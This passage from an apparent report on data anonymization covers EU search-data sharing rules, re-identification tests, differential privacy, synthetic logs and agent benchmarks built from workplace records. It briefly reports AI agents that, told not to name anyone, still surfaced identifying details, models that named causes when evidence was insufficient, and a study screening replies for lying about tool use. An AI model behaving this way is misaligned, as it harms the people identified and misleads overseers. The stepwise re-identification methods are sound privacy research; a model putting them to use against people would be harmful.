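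An independent auditor checks the recipient before it gets access, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order an extra audit at any time.

These rules are stricter than a promise not to look, and d'Entremont and colleagues found them fairly comprehensive against a checklist from Ontario's privacy regulator. But the rules bind the search engines through contracts, so the claim that the data are anonymous depends partly on the kind of measure that the EDPB accepts only as a supplement.

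### Google's own attack

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had tested an earlier April draft of the measures. The test used one week of Irish searches and involved 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts over at least two months. Alphabet reported that the team identified several people in under two hours. According to PPC Land, Alphabet told a Politico newsletter that the team had linked some of those people to sensitive details such as pregnancy.

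The Commission objected that the tests were neither representative nor realistic. It also argued that a query or web address may point to a smaller area than the released region, but doesn't show which person in the group typed it. A name in a query usually isn't the searcher's either, it said, because people rarely search for themselves. The Commission ran its own tests of how well a language model could identify queries from the same user. In groups of 1,000 queries, the model's accuracy fell to as little as 10% for moderately similar queries and was close to random guessing for dissimilar ones.

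Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Google didn't want to hand the data to competitors, and confirmed that it had paid several participants in the public consultation. The Commission was defending its own proposal, but it took some of the weaknesses seriously enough to change the rules. It raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, removed more fields and limited the groups of related queries to three.

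Alphabet's result shows that a skilled team could identify some people under the April draft. It doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many people the team tried to identify and how many guesses were wrong. It also doesn't apply directly to the stricter final version.

### The motivated intruder test

D'Entremont and colleagues tested the final version between October 19 and November 9, 2026. Google paid for the study and checked the matches but had no role in the study's design. The six testers had six months of searches from Germany, France, Spain, Poland, Ireland and Belgium. They played the role of an analyst at a rival search engine who breaks the rules and looks for people in the data.

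In the main attack, the testers started with people and looked for their searches:

1. They collected names from public sources, mostly conference programs, and added details such as employer, languages, hobbies and hometown.
2. Google's Gemini model picked out distinctive search terms from each profile, and the testers retrieved queries that matched these terms in the right region and week.
3. Gemini compared the retrieved queries with the profiles and proposed matches. In the later, more automated runs, the testers passed these on without reviewing them.
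4. Google compared each proposed match with the account behind the search.

A match counted as correct if at least one of the short groups of queries came from the named person's account.

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
| Matched to at least one search by the testers | 1,972 |
| Correct, according to Google | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear, for example because the searcher wasn't signed in | 761 |

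The testers identified 0.094% of their targets, or about one in 1,060. They spent 283 hours in all, or about three hours per correct match. That is €105 per match at the average EU labor cost, not counting Gemini or Google's checks.

That is cheap, but a real attacker would get less for the money, because without access to Google's accounts they would have a list of 1,972 names and no way to tell which 93 were right. Even plausible matches can be wrong. The testers proposed 243 matches by looking for people who had traveled to an event and searched for things in their home region. Google confirmed none of them and found 173 to be wrong.

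Using automated matching without human review, the testers identified 0.122% of their targets, compared with 0.045% when they reviewed the matches. But only 5.2% of the unreviewed matches were correct, compared with 11.3% of the reviewed ones, excluding matches for which Google had no answer.

The correct matches also revealed little. In a typical case, Google confirmed only one group of at most three queries, so the attacker would learn far less than the reporters who read Arnold's searches.

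The testers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from unusual searches and looking for the person behind them. They spent 32 hours on 24 searches or search clusters and found two possible matches. Google checked suspected matches only in batches of at least ten, so nobody knows whether these two were right. Finding so few matches suggests that this attack is harder, but 24 attempts are too few to establish a rate.

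### How the researchers set the threshold

To decide whether 0.094% was insignificant, d'Entremont and colleagues had calculated a limit before the test.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest published limit for sensitive data that aren't public | Taken from existing standards | 5% |
| Adjust for errors in the data and for matches that nobody can verify | 5% × 0.9 × 0.23 | About 1% |
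| Find the share of people, V, that attackers could identify without exceeding this limit | 1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) = 0.01 | V = 2.35% |
| Divide this share among five teams of attackers | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.0235 | p = 0.47% |

The 0.9 in the second row comes from assuming that a match needs two facts, each wrong 5% of the time. The 0.23 comes from earlier studies in which researchers could verify only 23% of suspected matches. A test that counts only verified matches misses some real ones, so the researchers lowered the limit to compensate. This adjustment is probably stricter than necessary, because Google could settle 61% of the matches.

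In the third row, 0.3 is the assumed probability of a deliberate attack, a customary value for organizations with ordinary safeguards. The assumed probability of a data breach, 0.126, comes from American health data. Neither value is specific to search engines.

The last row allows for several teams that each find different people. The researchers simulated teams whose chances were slightly correlated, but the simple formula in the table gives the same answer.

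The measured rate is one fifth of the threshold. Some changes in the assumptions would remove this margin:

| Assumption | Measured rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094% | 0.47% |
| Probability of a deliberate attack is 50% | 0.094% | 0.32% |
| 25 teams attack instead of five | 0.094% | About 0.09% |
| All unclear matches are correct | 0.867% | 0.47% |

The last row is very pessimistic. If the unclear matches were correct 7.7% of the time, like the settled ones, they would add about 58 people and raise the rate to roughly 0.15%. About half of the unclear matches would have to be correct for the rate to reach the threshold.

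The results also differ between groups. The rate was 0.671% in the Belgian district of Mechelen, but that was one person out of 149. The most successful strategy, an automated search for people at events, identified 0.327% of 7,029 targets, which is below the original threshold and slightly above the stricter one.

A percentage may not be able to show that data are anonymous. The six countries have about 255 million residents, and 0.47% of them is 1.2 million people. A team with enough time to look for everyone could identify that many and still stay within the limit. Under the draft guidelines, the risk must be insignificant for each individual, and an attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person.

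One EDPB example supports the opposite conclusion. An attacker infers the salaries of a large workforce, gets one right and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't consider this attack effective, because the attacker has too little confidence about any one person. The 93 people correctly identified among 1,972 suspected matches are in a similar position. This seems a better argument for calling the risk low than the 0.47% threshold, but it would fail if attackers could sort the correct matches from the wrong ones.

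### What the test left out

The attack was easier than usual in some ways because the targets were mostly people with detailed public profiles, such as conference speakers, and the testers faced no auditors or penalties. It was harder in other ways because the testers couldn't use a search engine's own records of its users, which a real recipient would have. For ethical reasons, they also didn't try to identify friends or relatives, whose private circumstances they might have known.

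The testers also didn't look for names that Google's software had missed, and the second technical step depends on detecting names. D'Entremont and colleagues calculate that a detector would need to find at least 88% of the identifiers to keep the risk acceptable, or 97.6% if the limit includes their adjustment for errors and unverifiable matches. They don't know how well Google's detectors perform. The higher figure would be hard to reach for short queries in dozens of languages, given how often detectors missed names in log lines and web addresses.

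Google's funding is a limited concern because a low identification rate didn't help Google's case against the Commission, and Google had no obvious reason to reject correct matches. The paper's criticism of gaps in the Commission's rules suits Google, but readers can check those gaps against the published decision.

### People named in the searches

The largest of these gaps concerns people who appear in a query they didn't type. The European Commission interprets the law as protecting only the users who searched. In its example, when someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide who searched, but not Mbappé's name.

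The filter lets through any name that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for. That could include a local doctor or someone in a widely reported court case, as well as celebrities. A query may link that person to an illness or an accusation. The dataset as a whole therefore remains personal data, and the search engines that receive it have to comply with the GDPR.

The Commission could hardly have promised more without removing most names, which competitors need to improve their results. A rule that separates searchers from the people they search for is also hard to apply, because it is often unclear whom a query concerns. In a company archive, a promise limited to authors would not cover Albers, who is a customer, or Jansen's son.

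### The Spirit Airlines archive

On November 17, 2026, a U.S. bankruptcy court approved Spirit Airlines' sale of its internal data to Google for $10 million. The airline had stopped flying in May. The archive contains an estimated 100 million e-mails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Google plans to use the data to train AI models.

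*Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) lists other records in the original agreement, including time cards, payroll records, tax forms and employee data going back to 1986. The agreement protected customers' privacy but didn't mention employees' privacy. Google alone would have nominated the company that removed the identifying information.

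The flight attendants' union, AFA-CWA, objected to the sale. Other unions also opposed it, and 121 members of Congress criticized it. EPIC, where Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji work, filed a brief in support of AFA-CWA. The messages could show who had organized against management, who was ill and what employees had said about their families or religion.

Google then accepted new terms, and AFA-CWA withdrew its objection on November 9. Google won't receive:

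- health and medical data
- results of alcohol and drug tests
- safety and disciplinary records
- identification documents

The remaining data must go through what the union called a "rigorous de-identification process". An independent assessor, chosen with the union, must review the result. Google also promised not to re-identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane found that the procedures comply with data protection law.

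Leaving out whole categories effectively protects records that have their own files, but it works less well for messages, because people discuss the same subjects there. A pilot's drug test may be in an excluded file while a Teams message explains why the pilot was missing from the schedule. Whether the message reveals the test depends on how well identifying details are removed, and the size of the archive makes errors likely. If only one Teams message in ten contained a name, and software found 99.9% of those names, it would still miss about 50,000.

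The search data and the Spirit archive also differ in how much a reader can link together. The Commission limits each group to three queries, while the buyer of an archive for training agents has good reasons to keep long conversations and consistent tokens. The published accounts of the Spirit terms don't mention a limit on how long a token may last, a maximum re-identification rate or a test like the one by d'Entremont and colleagues.

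Enforcement is another weak point. In October, before the parties had settled the final terms, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji argued that neither the employees nor their union could enforce a promise between Spirit and Google, because they weren't parties to the contract. Smalley reports that the union has a role in choosing the assessor, but mentions no right for individual employees to sue.

### What outsiders can check

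The people in the data can see few of these measures. Most can be checked independently only if someone outside the company is given access.

| Measure | Google's search data | Spirit archive |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fields or types of records | Recipients can see which fields are missing | The assessor can review the result |
| Minimum numbers of users | Google has the counts needed to check them | No minimum reported |
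| Detecting names | The Commission reviews Google's choice of detectors | The assessor can look for missed names |
| Separate storage, access logs and deletion | Auditors check them regularly | No regular audits reported |
| Ban on re-identification | Auditors can examine the logs | No outside check reported |
| Resistance to attack | One independent team has tested it | No test reported |

Even a researcher with the search data can't check every rule. D'Entremont and colleagues counted the searches in 377,085 groups and found that the smallest group contained 1,245 sets of related queries. This is compatible with the minimum of 1,000 users but doesn't prove that the minimum was met, because one person can make many searches and the data no longer show who made them.

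The public gets much less information. Google must publish a list of the search engines that receive the data, state whether they have audit reports, and announce when one loses access. Users can learn who has the data, but not how well the protections work.

The ban on re-identification is the hardest measure to verify. Access logs can show that an analyst ran a suspicious query inside the separate environment, but not that the analyst remembered an unusual search and later, at home, looked the person up. They also can't show that a Google employee recognized a former Spirit pilot in a message.

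## Synthetic logs and differential privacy

A publisher relies less on a ban on re-identification if the released data would have been almost the same without any one person's records. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's records can affect the release.

### The guarantee

Suppose a program M calculates something from a dataset, adds random noise and publishes the result. D and D′ are two versions of the dataset, one with a particular person's records and one without. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

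Pr(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) is in O) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit, and it is zero in some methods.

If δ is zero, ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether Marta Jansen is in the data:

| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | A 50% suspicion rises to at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
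|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 20 | 485 million | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn less. Unlike k-anonymity, the limit holds no matter what the attacker already knows, even if they have everyone else's records.

### Noise in a job count

Suppose the invented research cluster wants to publish how many jobs ran out of memory in March. The true number is 340. A common method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The average size of this noise is

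largest change that one protected unit can make to the count / ε

If the unit is a single job, adding or removing it changes the count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the mean error is therefore 1, and the published count might be 341. But one user may have run 200 of those jobs. Hiding that user requires noise with a mean error of 200, so the published count could easily be 140 or 540. An error of 200 would hardly matter in a count of 50,000.

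| Protected unit | Largest change to the count | Mean error at ε = 1 | What readers may still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event, such as the log line that records the failure | 1 | 1 | Facts from the job's other log lines |
| One job | 1 | 1 | The habits of a user with many jobs |
| One person with at most 200 jobs | 200 | 200 | The habits of that person's organization |
| One organization with at most 20,000 jobs | 20,000 | 20,000 | Patterns common to many organizations |

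A publisher who reports only "ε = 1" has therefore not said whether the guarantee covers a single job or all of a user's jobs. If the noise was set for single jobs, a user with 200 jobs gets a guarantee of only ε = 200, which is worthless.

The publisher also has to limit how many jobs it counts per person. In the French physics log, the busiest user submitted about 12.5 million jobs, and noise large enough to hide that user would ruin most statistics. The publisher can instead count at most 200 jobs from each user, but the total will then be far too low.

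### Repeated releases and company secrets

If a publisher releases the same count many times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results to recover the true number. Under the basic rule, the ε values of releases about the same person add up. A cluster that publishes a weekly count with ε = 1 per person reaches ε = 52 after a year for someone who works every week. To keep the yearly total at 1, each weekly release would have to use ε = 1/52, which would raise the mean error from 200 to 10,400. More precise accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with each release.

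*SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) describes a system through which organizations share what users ask their AI agents to do. If an organization tunes the system on one differentially private release and then publishes another from the same records, both the trial release and the published one count against its privacy budget.

A privacy guarantee for each person doesn't protect a company's secrets. It can hide whether the customer Albers appears in the fraud desk's tickets, but not that the number of tickets doubled in a year. Chakraborty and Gupta likewise warn that their system doesn't hide a clinic's overall mix of cases. *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces* (Jin, Hè and Apostolaki, 2025) describes a rival who wants to find out whether a company uses a certain application. The rival generates traffic with that application, then looks for the same pattern in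 the company's synthetic traffic.

If one company supplies the whole archive and makes itself the protected unit under differential privacy, the release would have to look almost the same as one made without any of its records, so nobody would pay for it.

### How developers make synthetic logs

Agents need records to work through, and a table of noisy counts doesn't provide any. Synthetic logs are artificial records that resemble real ones. Developers usually make them in three steps:

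1. They fit a model to real traces. A simple model might learn how often a failed login follows a password change, while newer ones are neural networks that learn to predict the next part of a record.
2. They draw new traces from the model.
3. They check fidelity, meaning how closely the new traces match the real ones, for example in their length, timing and order of events. They may also check usefulness by training a fault detector on the synthetic logs and testing it on real logs.

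*State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses held-out real logs for this last test. It also checks for synthetic traces that nearly duplicate the training data, which is necessary because a generator can achieve high fidelity by copying. Chu, MacMillan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* that perfectly faithful synthetic data would be identical to the original.

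### Synthetic records that expose real ones

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, measured how well synthetic tables protect the people in the original data. Their attacker tries to determine whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The attacker trains the same kind of generator many times, with and without that record, learns how the results differ, and then checks the published table for those differences.

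People with unusual records often remained detectable. Differential privacy protected them but made the data less useful. Two programs that were supposed to be differentially private also leaked information because they took metadata, such as the range of values in a column, directly from the real records. If only one user in a job log ever requested two terabytes of memory, a synthetic memory column that goes up to two terabytes would reveal that this user's job was in the original log.

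*Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li et al., 2025) tested four traffic generators on five datasets. In the worst case, the paper's attack recognized 88% of the training samples while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the others. That figure may be too high, because the other samples came from different types of traffic and the attack may have partly recognized the traffic type rather than the training samples themselves.

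The copied addresses are clearer evidence. NetSSM, a generator that writes packets byte by byte, reproduced more than 35% of the real source addresses in some datasets. In four of the five datasets, over 80% of the source addresses it produced were real. It was most likely to reproduce addresses that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data. A generator can therefore expose a system's busiest users as well as its most unusual ones.

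Tran and colleagues also treated NetSSM's training data in several ways and measured how often its output contained at least ten consecutive bytes copied from the original. They used the synthetic traffic to train a classifier, which then had to recognize types of devices or services in real traffic. These are the results for traffic between two machines:

| Treatment of the training data | Outputs with copied sequences | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
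|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | |
| One constant in place of all addresses | 0% | −11 points |
| A consistent pseudonym for each address | 0% | −5 points |
| Last part of each address removed | 0% | −4 points |
| Differentially private noise on selected fields, ε = 1 | 91% | −1 point |

The noise didn't prevent copying because the researchers added it only to fields such as packet size, not to addresses. A seller could truthfully advertise "differential privacy with ε = 1" for such data, even though the guarantee wouldn't cover the addresses.

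### One packet trace or one person

Chu and colleagues added the noise during training instead. At each step, the program limits how much any one sample can change the model and then adds noise to the update. They trained three generators on traces of at most ten packets, with ε between 0.1 and 4, and tested whether an attacker with access to the model's internals could recognize the training traces.

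When NetSSM was trained without differential privacy, at least 90% of the traces that the attacker identified as training data were correctly identified, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training with differential privacy made the attack less successful. It made no difference for NetDiffusion, which turns traffic into images, because the attack did no better than guessing even without it. Those images are mostly blank, so the generator may have learned too little about its training data to reveal what was in it.

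Private training also barely affected the attack on the third generator, NetShare. Chu and colleagues attribute this to a training failure in which the generator produces too little variety. Starting from a model trained without privacy protection may also have contributed. If that model had already been trained on the same traces, noise added later couldn't protect them.

Two classifiers and a regression model did at least as well when trained on synthetic traffic generated with differential privacy as on synthetic traffic generated without it, perhaps because the noise kept the generators from overfitting.

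Jin and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion because they tried to detect a traffic source, such as a person or a server, instead of a single trace. Their attacker has other traffic from the same source, perhaps recorded at a café, and trains a neural network to recognize the source's typical packet sizes and timing. The attacker then looks for the same patterns in the synthetic data, without needing any addresses.

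This attack found sources in several datasets even when NetShare used differential privacy. Protecting whole sources instead of single packets or connections made the synthetic traffic too inaccurate to use. The datasets contained only 45 to 217 sources each, so the exact success rates may not apply to a large network. The two studies are compatible because Chu and colleagues protected ten packets at a time, far fewer than the millions a person sends.

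Releasing more synthetic data made the leak worse. For a generator with ε = 20, releasing ten times as much traffic reduced privacy by 160% on the researchers' scale. A developer who needs months of background activity for an agent test would want the larger amount.

### The Topics API release

Google has published synthetic data with a strict differential privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's data. The data imitate the outputs of the Topics API, through which Chrome tells websites about a visitor's interests. Each week the browser picks a user's five main topics from a list of 469. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (Dick, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which are meant to let outside researchers study the API's re-identification risk without seeing anyone's real topics.

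The researchers took two weeks of data from more than 100 million users and counted how many had each pair of topics in the same week, and how many had one topic in the first week and another in the second. This gave about 330,000 statistics. Each user has five topics a week, so they affect at most 10 of the counts for each week and 25 of the counts across weeks. The researchers added normally distributed noise to give each user differential privacy with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 10⁻¹⁵. Adding or removing one person can therefore make any result at most three times as likely, apart from δ.

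The researchers then fitted a model with 500 types of user to the noisy statistics and drew artificial users from it. Neither step accessed the real data, so neither used any more of the privacy budget, and the researchers could publish as many artificial users as they liked.

| Property | Match between synthetic and real data |
|---|---|
| How common each topic and pair of topics is, and how topics change from week to week | Nearly all within 0.1 percentage points; for the more common ones, three quarters within 20% of the true value |
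| Number of different topics a user has over four weeks | 89% correlation, although the model wasn't fitted to it |
| Success of two re-identification attacks among 10 million users | Below 1% in both, with differences no larger than the normal variation between runs |

The last row matters most because the researchers made the data to study re-identification. They warn that its other properties may be wrong, and that the method assumes users' interests change in the same way from week to week.

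A company would have trouble copying this success. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the typical noise is between 40 and 90 users per count. That is negligible if 0.1% of 100 million people, or 100,000, share a pair of topics. In a company with 1,000 employees, the same noise would hide everything except habits shared by a large part of the staff. Employees also leave far more than five entries a week in their company's logs.

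### Private requests to AI agents

*Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (2025) applies the same combination of methods to event logs. Chakraborty and Gupta's system handles data closer to agent transcripts. Examples of earlier requests help an agent with thousands of tools find the right one for each new request. In their scenario, five clinics want to share such examples, but a request like "latest potassium panel for the patient seen on Tuesday" reveals something about a patient. The clinics therefore train a shared model with differential privacy and use it to generate artificial requests. They also publish noisy counts of how often agents used each tool, which determine how many requests the model generates for that tool.

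Chakraborty and Gupta tested this with ε = 4 on 2,159 tools. The table shows how often one of their two search models returned a correct tool in its first five results.

| Information about each tool | Tools with earlier requests | Tools without earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 32.5% | 46.9% |
| Plus requests written from public documentation | 41.2% | 53.2% |
| Plus requests from the private model | 57.4% | 44.3% |
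| Plus the original requests, without privacy | 58.9% | 49.0% |

The private requests were nearly as helpful as the originals for tools that people had used. For unused tools, they were worse than public requests, which were written without any private data. This was partly because noise gave about 260 of the 1,602 unused tools a false history of use. With the second search model, the gain for used tools was about 10 points instead of 25, and the results for unused tools were too close to show whether public or private requests worked better.

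The guarantee covers one request, so it wouldn't hide a doctor who sends hundreds. The test measured only usefulness. Its noise came from public random numbers, so anyone could subtract it, and language models had written the original requests. The system produces single requests, while an agent's transcript can contain hundreds of connected steps.

Longer texts are harder to imitate. *DP-RFT* (2026) prints a real meeting transcript in which a design team discusses an iPod-like button. An older method, run without any privacy noise, produced an angry speech about security and running a marathon blindfolded. An agent searching the generated text for a decision about the button would find nothing, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

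### Rare incidents

The incidents most worth testing are often rare, and differential privacy makes rare events hard to reproduce. Suppose Jansen's directory failure appears only in Jansen's records. A generator trained without them might still include such a failure in its synthetic log by chance, with a probability of, say, 0.1%. If the guarantee protects each person with ε = 1, adding Jansen's records can raise that probability to at most 0.27%, ignoring δ. If five people's records describe the failure, the limit is about 15%. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so they apply to any generator with this guarantee.

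Differentially private synthetic logs can preserve ordinary background activity and incidents that affect hundreds of people. A developer could use differentially private statistics to decide how many tickets arrive on a Monday or how often jobs fail, and then write the unusual incidents separately.

Inventing a workplace avoids the use of real records, and it can also make the invented records consistent with each other. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) generates the records of an invented company to test whether models can detect employees who misuse their access. A conventional program decides what happens and writes the logs, and language models only supply the wording of messages, so the logs and messages can't contradict each other about who did what. When models generate everything, the records can contain errors. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), an agent and an image generator take turns producing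 the screens of an invented phone session, and the screens sometimes contain distorted text or contradict earlier ones.

Invented incidents may also be too tidy. *AnomalyGen* (2026) avoids some guesswork by deriving logs from a program's source code. It works out which sequences of log messages the code could produce, and a language model checks whether they are plausible and fills in the details. This can uncover failures that nobody has recorded, but only those that arise in the code. For example, it might show that Jansen's program can run out of memory, but not that the program's only maintainer would be at the children's hospital until ten.

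## Designing agent benchmarks from real deployments

Invented incidents are safe to publish, but a developer who wants to test an agent on ordinary confusion, such as a failed job whose only maintainer is away until ten, will probably use real records. Several research teams have built benchmarks this way. The kind of records they started with affects what their benchmarks reveal about people at least as much as how they cleaned those records.

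### Server telemetry

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the cause of a software failure. It contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of telemetry from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. The data came from the AIOps Challenge, a yearly contest in managing computer systems, and consist of short messages from programs, traces of calls between services, and measurements such as processor load. The names in the paper's printed examples belong to machines, such as `Tomcat03`.

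Xu and colleagues rely on the contest organizers' anonymization and describe no privacy test of their own. But the benchmark excludes the most revealing records, the reports in which users and engineers describe a failure. The researchers couldn't get these because of privacy and security concerns, so a language model wrote the questions instead. A typical question names the system and the half hour in which it failed, then asks for the faulty component. A report like Gwen Pritchard's "can't log in" would give an agent much less information.

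The test is still hard. The best model in the 2025 paper solved 11.3% of the cases. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2, now an older model, diagnostic rules derived from solved failures. It solved 35.9% of the cases in a part of the online market that hadn't contributed to the rules. A developer can therefore test diagnosis without staff messages, but can't test whether an agent understands a vague complaint this way.

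### Coding sessions from public repositories

Records of people working with coding agents contain far more personal text. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and publishes them next to the code. A session includes what the developer typed, the agent's replies and the output of every command. The researchers redact the text with Presidio and TruffleHog, a program that looks for passwords and access keys.

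This redaction can't hide the developers' identities, since each session is linked to a public code change that normally carries its author's name. The developers chose to publish their logs, but the people mentioned in those logs didn't. If an agent opens a customer file while looking for a bug, the file's contents end up in the log.

Researchers can also collect sessions without developers opting in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 of the SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 found by searching GitHub for exported chat histories. The export tool saves these histories in a folder inside the project, so a developer could easily publish one by accident.

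*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks built from SWE-chat sessions after another round of redaction. A language model reads all the sessions that contributed to one piece of work and writes a list of requirements. The tested agent gets this list, the code as it was before the work began, and a packaged software environment that runs offline, but it never sees the conversation.

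The researchers did this to make the tasks complete, because in 87.6% of them the developer had added or changed requirements after the first message. It also protects privacy, since a requirement such as "update the directory without exceeding the memory limit" would preserve the task in Marta Jansen's incident and leave out the hospital. However, the release documents how each task was constructed, and every requirement cites the messages behind it. If the tasks came from a company's private archive, such citations would help anyone who obtained the original messages find those of the person behind a task.

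Lu and colleagues built a second benchmark, CropEnterprise, from a company's private development logs. The engineers who had written the code reviewed the tasks and endorsed over 94% of the items they checked. The researchers published the results but kept the tasks private.

### An employer's agent logs

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a benchmark made from a company archive. Its 281 released tasks come from a starting pool of 110,170 sessions in which an organization's employees used OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands.

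The team replaced names, accounts, file paths and private services, and rebuilt each workspace, sometimes with invented files that served the same purpose as the originals. A person reviewed every task for privacy, and the team rejected tasks they couldn't make safe without changing their meaning. They then audited all 281 finished packages and found no remaining personal identifiers, credentials or proprietary files.

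That is more checking than most publishers do, but an audit for leftover identifiers doesn't test whether people can be identified from the remaining text. Jansen's message about the children's hospital could pass such an audit once the names were removed. The small size of the release probably protects employees more than the audit does. It has one task for every 392 original sessions, so if the tasks come from many people, an attacker will find little to combine about any one employee.

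Such heavy filtering might have made the benchmark unrepresentative. To check, Lv and colleagues compared the tasks with the original sessions that used tools, by type of task, number of user messages, tools available and tools used. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), every difference was below 0.05. Other features may have changed more, since tasks that depended on private services or credentials were more likely to be filtered out.

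The employer authorized the use under its own rules for employee data, which isn't the same as asking each employee.

### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

OpenAI uses real conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says it used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and reported only aggregate findings.

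To measure how much the private data helped, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Predictions from recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for WildChat. The older public data were still useful despite the larger error.

| Records | What the makers removed or left out | What outsiders can get |
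|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Failure reports by users and engineers | All the telemetry, for non-commercial use |
| SWE-chat | Identifiers and access keys that two programs detected | The sessions, with links to public code |
| CropChat | Further identifiers; the agent doesn't see the conversations | The tasks and the tested agents' transcripts |
| CropEnterprise | The tasks themselves | Results |
| RealClawBench | Raw logs, names, accounts, private services | 281 cleaned tasks |
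| OpenAI's conversation tests | Account-linked and other identifying information | Overall rates |

No published study appears to have tried to identify anyone by name in any of these collections. The nearest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who linked programmers' anonymous coding sessions to earlier sessions by the same people.

### Traces made for research

Two other benchmarks look similar but don't contain any organization's working records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a set of 380 recorded runs of three agent systems on public test problems, published unedited. The runs are real, but the only people in them are those who appear in the public problems or in what the agents looked up.

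For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) wrote a program that generates 312 traces about invented tickets, documents and orders. In 216 of them, one component picks the wrong record and the damage appears only several steps later.

Neither TraceElephant nor TelemetrySuffBench had employees to protect, so both could remove information just to measure the effect. In TraceElephant, the default method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with the full trace and in 19% without the agents' inputs. In TelemetrySuffBench, five models found the step in 34% to 97% of cases with full traces. When the traces contained only metadata, the models still recognized nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When the traces hid only which record a component had selected and how, the models never found the origin. A consistent token could probably preserve that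 information without revealing a customer, as it did in Xu and colleagues' exported traces.

Excessive redaction can also produce scores that reflect guessing. Zhu and Pu made some pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes, so the only correct response was to decline to answer. Even when prompted to check whether the evidence was sufficient, two of the five models named a cause every time.

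### What agent tests add to the risk

An agent test connects tools that an attacker would otherwise have to connect. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees. A ticket shows that someone works in an office with a tenth of the staff, the scheduler log shows that they work nights, as one employee in 20 does, and a chat message mentions that their child is in hospital, which is true of one in 50. Each fact alone matches between 40 and 200 people. If the facts are independent, on average only 0.2 other employees would match all three by chance. Checking each tool separately for privacy risks would miss this, and removing the connections would break many tasks.

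An agent with web access can complete the identification even when it is told not to name anyone. In Wen and Li's tests, some configurations given such an instruction never gave a correct name but still retrieved the right person in up to 62% of the interviews. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still included details that set the person apart. Searches can also leak data, since an agent that pastes a sentence from a ticket into a search engine sends it to another company. Testing a commercial model through its provider's servers likewise sends the provider much of the workspace.

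Releasing agent transcripts can spread identifying details that were missed when the workspace was cleaned. Lu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on CropChat, three times each, and released the transcripts. A name overlooked in one task could therefore appear in up to 36 transcripts. Cleaning the workspace again wouldn't remove those copies or any names the agents had inferred.

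Benchmark records can also end up in training data, and a model may memorize them. Baumann and colleagues, for example, suggest using their ratings of coding sessions to train models. None of the benchmarks above measures how often training on workplace records makes a model repeat them.

### When identification wins the contest

Identifying the people in a benchmark can spoil its scores even if nobody wants to harm them. In 2011 the contest platform Kaggle published a social network with numbers in place of users' names and asked contestants to predict which of a list of possible connections were real. The network came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where many of the connections were public.

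Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) explain in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* how they won. They collected their own copy of part of Flickr and looked for users with many connections in both networks. They compared how these users were connected to each other to work out which number stood for which account, then matched more users through neighbors they had already matched. They could then look up the answers to much of the test in their own copy. For the rest, they used ordinary prediction methods, which they could train on the recovered answers.

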